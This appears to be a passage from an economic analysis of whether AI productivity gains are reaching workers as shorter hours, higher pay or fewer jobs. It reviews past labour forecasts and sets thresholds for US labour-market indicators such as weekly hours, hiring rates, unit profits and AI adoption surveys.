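| Forecast | What it predicted | What happened | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
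| Keynes, 1930, income | 4 to 8 times higher by 2030 | About 5 times higher in Britain by 2011 | None |
| Keynes, 1930, hours | 15-hour week by 2030 | About 35 hours for British men in 2011 | Division |
| Servan-Schreiber, 1967 | At most 1,100 hours a year by about 2000 | About 1,800 | Division |
| *The Triple Revolution*, 1964 | Ever fewer workers needed, no date | Unemployment of 3.5 per cent by 1969 | Technology, adoption and demand |
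| US automation commission, 1966 | No sharp break in productivity within ten years | Growth slowed after 1973 | None |
| Social Security actuaries, 1972 | Real pay up about 2.25 per cent a year | Pay fell behind prices in several years | Technology, since productivity slowed |
| Blinder, 2007 | 22 to 29 per cent of jobs could move abroad in a decade or two | No link between scores and job growth | Adoption |
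| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | 47 per cent of jobs at high risk, perhaps in a decade or two | High-risk jobs grew 7.4 per cent by 2018 | Adoption and demand, if read as job losses |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists in 5 to 10 years, so stop training them | More radiology jobs, with high pay | Technology at first, then demand |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2014 | Employment up 6.5 per cent by 2024 | Up 12.9 per cent | Demand |
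| AI researchers, 2024 | AI solves a Millennium-type problem in about 2054 | OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026 | Technology, too slow |

The table is not a random sample, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail. People tend to remember dramatic forecasts, which are wrong more often than dull ones. Few remember a 1960 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of offices that had installed computers, which found that over 80 per cent of the affected employees did routine work. Routine jobs did decline, mostly from the 1980s. The table also leaves out the typists and travel agents whose jobs disappeared.

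The official projections are the closest thing to an unbiased sample of forecasts, because the Bureau publishes them on a schedule and evaluates their accuracy whether or not they were right. They suggest that the mix of occupations usually changes slowly, and that it is hard to make a forecast much more accurate than one that assumes no change.

### Correcting today's forecasts

Estimates of what AI could do are better treated as upper limits unless they account for how much firms use it. On Korinek and colleagues' figures, use is still only about a tenth of the potential.

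Forecasters should also state separately how they expect people to take the gain. A reasonable starting assumption is that a fifth or less of the productivity gain will go to shorter weekly hours, and anyone who expects more should name the law, contract or change in taste that would cause it. Forecasters should estimate time off in retirement separately.

Predictions of job losses also need a baseline, because a growing population adds jobs even in industries where machines save labour. This is partly why employment kept rising through earlier scares. The American labour force is now growing more slowly, so this effect offsets less of any job loss.

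Forecasts of when AI will gain new abilities should probably move earlier. Forecasts of when it will affect national employment should move less, because the two have been only loosely linked in every case so far. Forecasts for single occupations need much wider ranges than either. In 2008 the Bureau projected that 3 in 100 programming jobs would disappear within ten years, but 41 in 100 did. Interpreting jobs grew twice as much as projected.

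## Which indicators give early notice

Nobody can check a forecast for 2030 yet, but American statistical agencies publish new figures every month, and some of these should move before the national totals for jobs and pay do. A good early indicator comes out quickly, has little random variation and has changed direction before the outcome in the past. Few series meet all three criteria, and only surveys of AI use measure AI directly.

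### Hours

Employers can cut hours faster than they can cut staff, so the workweek often shortens before layoffs begin. For this reason, the Conference Board, a business research group, includes the factory workweek in its index of leading indicators. The average private-sector week has been 34.4 hours since August 2026, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automated copy of the official figures, shows no change in November.

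Average weekly hours are published only to the nearest tenth. Across 136 million private jobs, a fall of 0.1 hours removes as much work as cutting about 400,000 jobs, while the payroll survey can detect a change of about 122,000 jobs in one month. In the three American booms, the average work week shortened by 0.2 to 0.5 per cent a year, or 0.07 to 0.17 hours at today's level. Rounding could hide a full year of such a decline. A fall to 34.1 hours that lasted three months would be hard to dismiss.

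Bad weather shortens the average workweek for a month, and changes in the mix of jobs also affect it. Rainey reported that leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs in November. Hotel and restaurant workers tend to have short weeks, so losses like these lengthen the average without anyone working more.

A second indicator is the number of people who work part-time because they can't get full-time hours. It rose by 339,000 in October to 4.8 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the whole increase came from shorter hours due to slack business. But the count is noisy. It jumped by 909,000 between September and November 2025, to 5.5 million, and had fallen to 4.4 million by August 2026.

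A rise in involuntary part-time work is more like hidden job loss than extra leisure. In late 2025 the labour economist Aaron Sojourner told S&P Global (2025) that employers were "cutting hours instead of cutting staff". If workers were taking AI gains as free time, the number working part-time for other reasons, such as family or study, should be growing. That number fell slightly between August and October, from 22.8 million to 22.7 million.

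Union contracts can give the longest notice. In 1990 the German metalworkers' union IG Metall agreed a 35-hour week that took full effect only in 1995. In the US the next big date is April 2028, when the car workers' contracts with the three Detroit carmakers expire. But so few US private-sector workers belong to unions that even a 32-hour week at the carmakers would matter mainly as an example to others.

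### Pay

The Employment Cost Index tracks what employers pay for a fixed mix of jobs, so it doesn't rise just because a firm lays off its lowest-paid staff. It rose 3.4 per cent in the year to June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Cost Index* (2026), with wages up 3.2 per cent and benefits 3.8 per cent. The rise in benefits may partly reflect more expensive health insurance. Employers' health insurance costs rose 5.7 per cent in the year to the first quarter, Indeed Hiring Lab reported, while real wages grew by only 0.1 per cent.

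In the better booms, real pay grew at least three quarters as fast as productivity. With productivity up 2.4 per cent and inflation at 3.7 per cent, the pay index would have to rise by about 5.5 per cent to match that, and its actual rise is far from that figure. The index moves slowly because most people's pay changes once a year, so it is good for confirming that a gain has reached workers but poor at giving early notice.

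New hires' pay should move before existing salaries, since firms can change an offer more easily. It would also help distinguish competition, which should raise offers to new hires in AI-exposed jobs, from profit sharing, which mostly benefits established staff. No official monthly series covers new hires' pay, and advertised wages on job sites are the closest substitute. A gap of under 2 per cent in advertised wages between exposed and other jobs would be weak evidence, since effects that small could not be detected even in the Danish payroll data.

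Unit labour costs rose 1.8 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output prices rose about 4.1 per cent. If productivity gains were going fully into pay, costs and prices would grow at about the same rate. The Conference Board treats unit labour costs in manufacturing as a lagging indicator, so they too tend to show a change late.

### Hiring and jobs

American employers hired 5.4 million people in October and 5.2 million left their jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Those are 3.4 and 3.3 per cent of employment, so changes in headcount depend on the small difference between two large flows. If the hiring rate fell to 3.1 per cent and departures stayed the same, employment would shrink by about 300,000 a month, even if layoffs didn't rise.

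The quits rate falls when workers doubt they can find another job. It fell slightly to 2.1 per cent in October, although 320,000 more people quit than in the same month a year earlier.

Job openings are a weaker guide. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the openings rate fell from 7.5 per cent in March 2022 to 4.0 per cent in December 2025, and no recession followed. Revisions are also large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) first put openings for October 2025 at 7.7 million, but the latest release implies about 7.1 million.

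In October, the most recent month with figures, job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, though the Bureau's summary lists only the first as a notable change. These are two of the fields that look most vulnerable to AI, so the increases don't fit a simple story of AI replacing office workers. However, the hiring rate didn't change, and openings don't always lead to hires.

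The payroll study of young workers shows the clearest gap by AI exposure, but its data start in 2021 and include no recession. A gap that spread to experienced workers would be more alarming than one that widened slightly further among beginners.

Surveys that ask executives about AI and their own firm are more useful than announced hiring plans. Employers have announced 678,188 hires this year, up 36 per cent, but about 72 per cent of them are seasonal, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). American executives last expected AI to cut employment by 1.2 per cent over three years, and a forecast twice as large would be worth taking seriously.

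### Profits and the labour share

Unit profits, the profit nonfinancial corporations make on each unit of output, grew at an annual rate of 43.0 per cent in the second quarter and 16.9 per cent in the third. Growth measured over four quarters was much steadier, at 17.8 and 18.7 per cent, so the four-quarter rate is more useful to watch. Corporate profits peaked in 1997 and 2006, well before the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09, so falling profits are a fairly good warning of a downturn.

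Rising unit profits are weaker evidence of an AI effect when prices are also rising fast. Unit profit growth that stayed above 10 per cent a year after output price inflation had dropped to 2 or 3 per cent would be stronger evidence, because firms would then be gaining mostly from lower costs.

The labour share has fallen by roughly 0.4 points a year since 2000 and by 1.2 points in the latest year, to 52.7 per cent. Tariffs and the accounting for software can lower it without any change in pay, and revisions also make it harder to interpret. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics put the share's four-quarter fall at 1.6 per cent of its level, but on the December figures it was about 2.3 per cent. Another fall of more than a point by late 2027 would be well outside both the trend and the revisions.

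### AI adoption

Changes in these series can be attributed to AI only if firms are using it. The Census Bureau asks a national sample of firms about AI every two weeks in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 per cent said they used it and 20 to 23 per cent expected to within six months, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

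The measured adoption rate depends heavily on how the survey words its question. Until late 2025 the survey asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that did rose from 4.6 per cent in early 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025, according to Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the rate jumped to about 18 per cent, largely because the question was broader.

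Other surveys give even higher figures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the 18 per cent of firms using AI employ 32 per cent of workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work. Because the figures differ between surveys, it makes sense to follow changes within one survey.

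Firms' stated plans have predicted AI adoption fairly well, though the record is short. In early 2025 about 9 per cent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption had roughly reached that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The next round was slightly less accurate, as firms surveyed around the turn of the year expected adoption of 22 per cent, and it was still no higher than 20 per cent in early May.

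The speed of adoption may matter as much as its level. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models two transitions that end up automating the same amount of work. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its final level in one, and 4.4 years in the other. Retraining places are limited, so the faster transition creates longer queues and more people give up. In that transition, 26 per cent of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 8 per cent in the slower one.

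In that model adoption follows an S-shaped curve. The ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows at a constant rate κ (the Greek letter kappa), which gives a simple formula:

> years from 10 to 90 per cent = ln 81 / κ, or about 4.4 / κ

On the old Census question, the ratio grew 2.3-fold in about 20 months, so κ was about 0.5 and the whole transition would take about nine years. The planned rise from 18 to 22 per cent in six months gives the same result. Both calculations are rough because they assume that every firm eventually adopts AI, and because they count firms, while the model describes work. Starting from 20 per cent, adoption would reach about 24 per cent after six months on the nine-year path and about 29 per cent on Levy Yeyati's fast path. A rise of more than five points in six months would suggest that adoption was speeding up.

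If the model is right, some displaced workers will never be counted in the unemployment rate. Participation among people aged 25 to 54 is a better indicator of this displacement than overall participation, which also falls as the population ages.

### The indicators and their thresholds

Official agencies set no thresholds for detecting an AI effect. The thresholds in the last column are judgements based on how noisy each series is and, where there is a record, how fast it has changed in the past.

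| Indicator | Reading | Delay | Usual noise | Has it turned early? | Movement that would matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly hours | 34.4, November 2026 | 1 week | Rounding, weather | Often, in factories before recessions | 34.1 or less for three months |
| Involuntary part-time work | 4.8 million, October 2026 | 1 week | Up to 0.9 million in two months | Yes, it rose during 2007 | Above 5.5 million for three months |
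| Working-time clauses | No 32-hour week for US car workers | None | Little | Yes, five years ahead in Germany | A shorter week on full pay for 100,000 workers |
| Employment Cost Index | +3.4% over the year to June 2026 | 1 month | Small | No, it lags | 1.8 points above inflation for two quarters |
| New hires' pay in exposed jobs | No official series | — | Unknown | Unknown | A gap of over 2% for a year |
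| Unit labour costs | +1.8% over four quarters | 5 weeks | About 1 point on quarterly rates | No, they lag | Growth matching output prices for a year |
| Hiring rate | 3.4%, October 2026 | 1 month | About 0.1 points | Short record, from 2000 | 3.1% or less for three months |
| Quits rate | 2.1%, October 2026 | 1 month | About 0.1 points | Short record, from 2000 | 1.8% or less for three months |
| Under-25s in exposed jobs | 19% gap, June 2026 | Irregular | Differs widely between sources | Unknown | A gap among experienced workers |
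| Job openings rate | 4.6%, October 2026 | 1 month | Revisions of up to half a million jobs | False alarm after 2022 | A fall in exposed fields only |
| Executives' plans | −1.2% over three years, US | Irregular | Wide answer ranges | Moderate for one-year plans | −2.5% |
| Unit profits | +18.7% over four quarters | 10 weeks | Very large by quarter | Yes, before two recessions | Above 10% once price growth slows |
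| Labour share | 52.7%, third quarter of 2026 | 5 weeks | A few tenths of a point | No | Another 1-point fall in a year |
| Firms using AI | 17 to 20%, to May 2026 | Days | Question wording | Plans were right once, then a little high | +5 points in six months |

### Reading them together

A single indicator rarely shows how productivity gains are divided among hours, wages and headcount. A fall in total hours, for instance, can mean either a shorter working week or fewer jobs, so the table combines four measures.

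| What is happening | Weekly hours | Employment | Real hourly pay | Unit profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain goes to shorter hours | Falling | Steady | Rising with productivity | Flat |
| Gain goes to pay | Flat | Steady | Rising with productivity | Flat |
| Gain goes to owners, with fewer workers | Flat | Weak hiring | Lagging | Rising |
| Recession | Falling | Falling | Varies | Falling |
| Latest year | Up 0.2 hours | Nearly flat | Up 0.7%, against 2.4% for productivity | Up 18.7% |

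The latest year looks most like the third row. In August, Indeed Hiring Lab thought that output rising while hours stayed nearly flat pointed to an emerging structural shift, possibly including early effects of AI. That may be right, but a shrinking labour force also keeps hours flat, and price increases explain much of the rise in profits.

A weak labour market can easily be mistaken for the effects of AI. When demand drops, firms first stop hiring beginners, openings fall and involuntary part-time work rises. Unit profits are the most useful check, since they normally fall in a slump but should rise if firms are producing the same output with fewer people. Comparing industries exposed to AI with other industries also helps. Neither check will work perfectly in a recession, because that may be when firms make the job cuts that AI already allows.

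### Revisions

Early readings often change by more than the effect people are looking for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.6 per cent, then raised it to 4.9 per cent a month later, mainly because new data showed more output. These are annual rates, which magnify a quarter's change about fourfold, so the revision raised the estimated level of productivity by only about 0.3 per cent.

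The revisions to hourly pay were even more awkward. Growth in the second quarter was 2.7 per cent in the August release and 2.6 per cent in the September one, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Later figures for productivity and unit labour costs imply about 4.0 per cent in November and 3.0 per cent in December, after the Bureau cut its estimate by one point. Within five weeks, that revision had weakened November's evidence that pay was catching up.

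Job counts can also give false alarms. The Bureau first reported 29,000 new jobs for September 2026, then revised the figure to 60,000 and later to 3,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that November's loss surprised economists, who had expected a gain of 90,000. That gap of 96,000 is within the survey's margin of error. Three-month averages and four-quarter changes avoid most of these false alarms.

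Last year's government shutdown also makes comparisons with autumn 2025 less reliable than usual. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no household data for October. It published September's Employment Cost Index more than five weeks late, with fewer employers responding (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025).

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts and the reasons employers give for them. Its count of cuts blamed on AI changes too much from month to month to reflect AI's actual effect on work, though it makes headlines because it sounds like a direct measure. Employers blamed AI for 6,280 cuts in November 2025 (*Challenger Report*, 2025) and 142 in December (*Challenger Report December 2025*, 2026). The count rose from 1,265 in October 2026 to 20,992 in November.

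A few companies can move the total. In *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) reports 16,807 job cuts in consumer products in November and 15,790 in Ohio, up from 1,380 in Ohio a year earlier. Procter & Gamble, which is based in Cincinnati, had just announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, citing AI among the reasons. This four-year plan probably accounts for much of the increase.

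Employers have attributed 142,393 cuts to AI so far this year, up 160 per cent. Mass federal layoffs inflated the 2025 total of announced cuts, but even excluding government, AI's share rose from about 6 to about 21 per cent. Some of that rise must reflect real changes in how companies plan their staffing, but some may come from employers citing AI because investors would rather hear about automation than weak sales.

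The numbers are also small. Employers blame AI for an average of about 13,000 cuts a month, in a country where they lay off or dismiss 1.6 million people a month. The count also misses jobs that firms leave unfilled, which seem to account for the effect on young workers.

### Attempts to get better data

US law requires most companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025 New York State added a question to its notice form about whether automation or other new technology had contributed. No company ticked the box in the first months. Either AI was rarely the direct cause, or companies that readily mention AI to investors are less willing to report it to a regulator.

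In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill. The last number would be the most valuable, because no existing statistic measures it. But employers would still judge the cause themselves, and a manager who never advertised a job may not know whether the reason was AI or the budget.

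The Census Bureau's survey offers a way around that problem. It already asks firms about their employees and hours, and between November 2025 and February 2026 it added questions on how they use AI (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). Researchers could compare changes in staff and hours at firms that start using AI with those at similar firms that don't, without asking anyone to name a cause.
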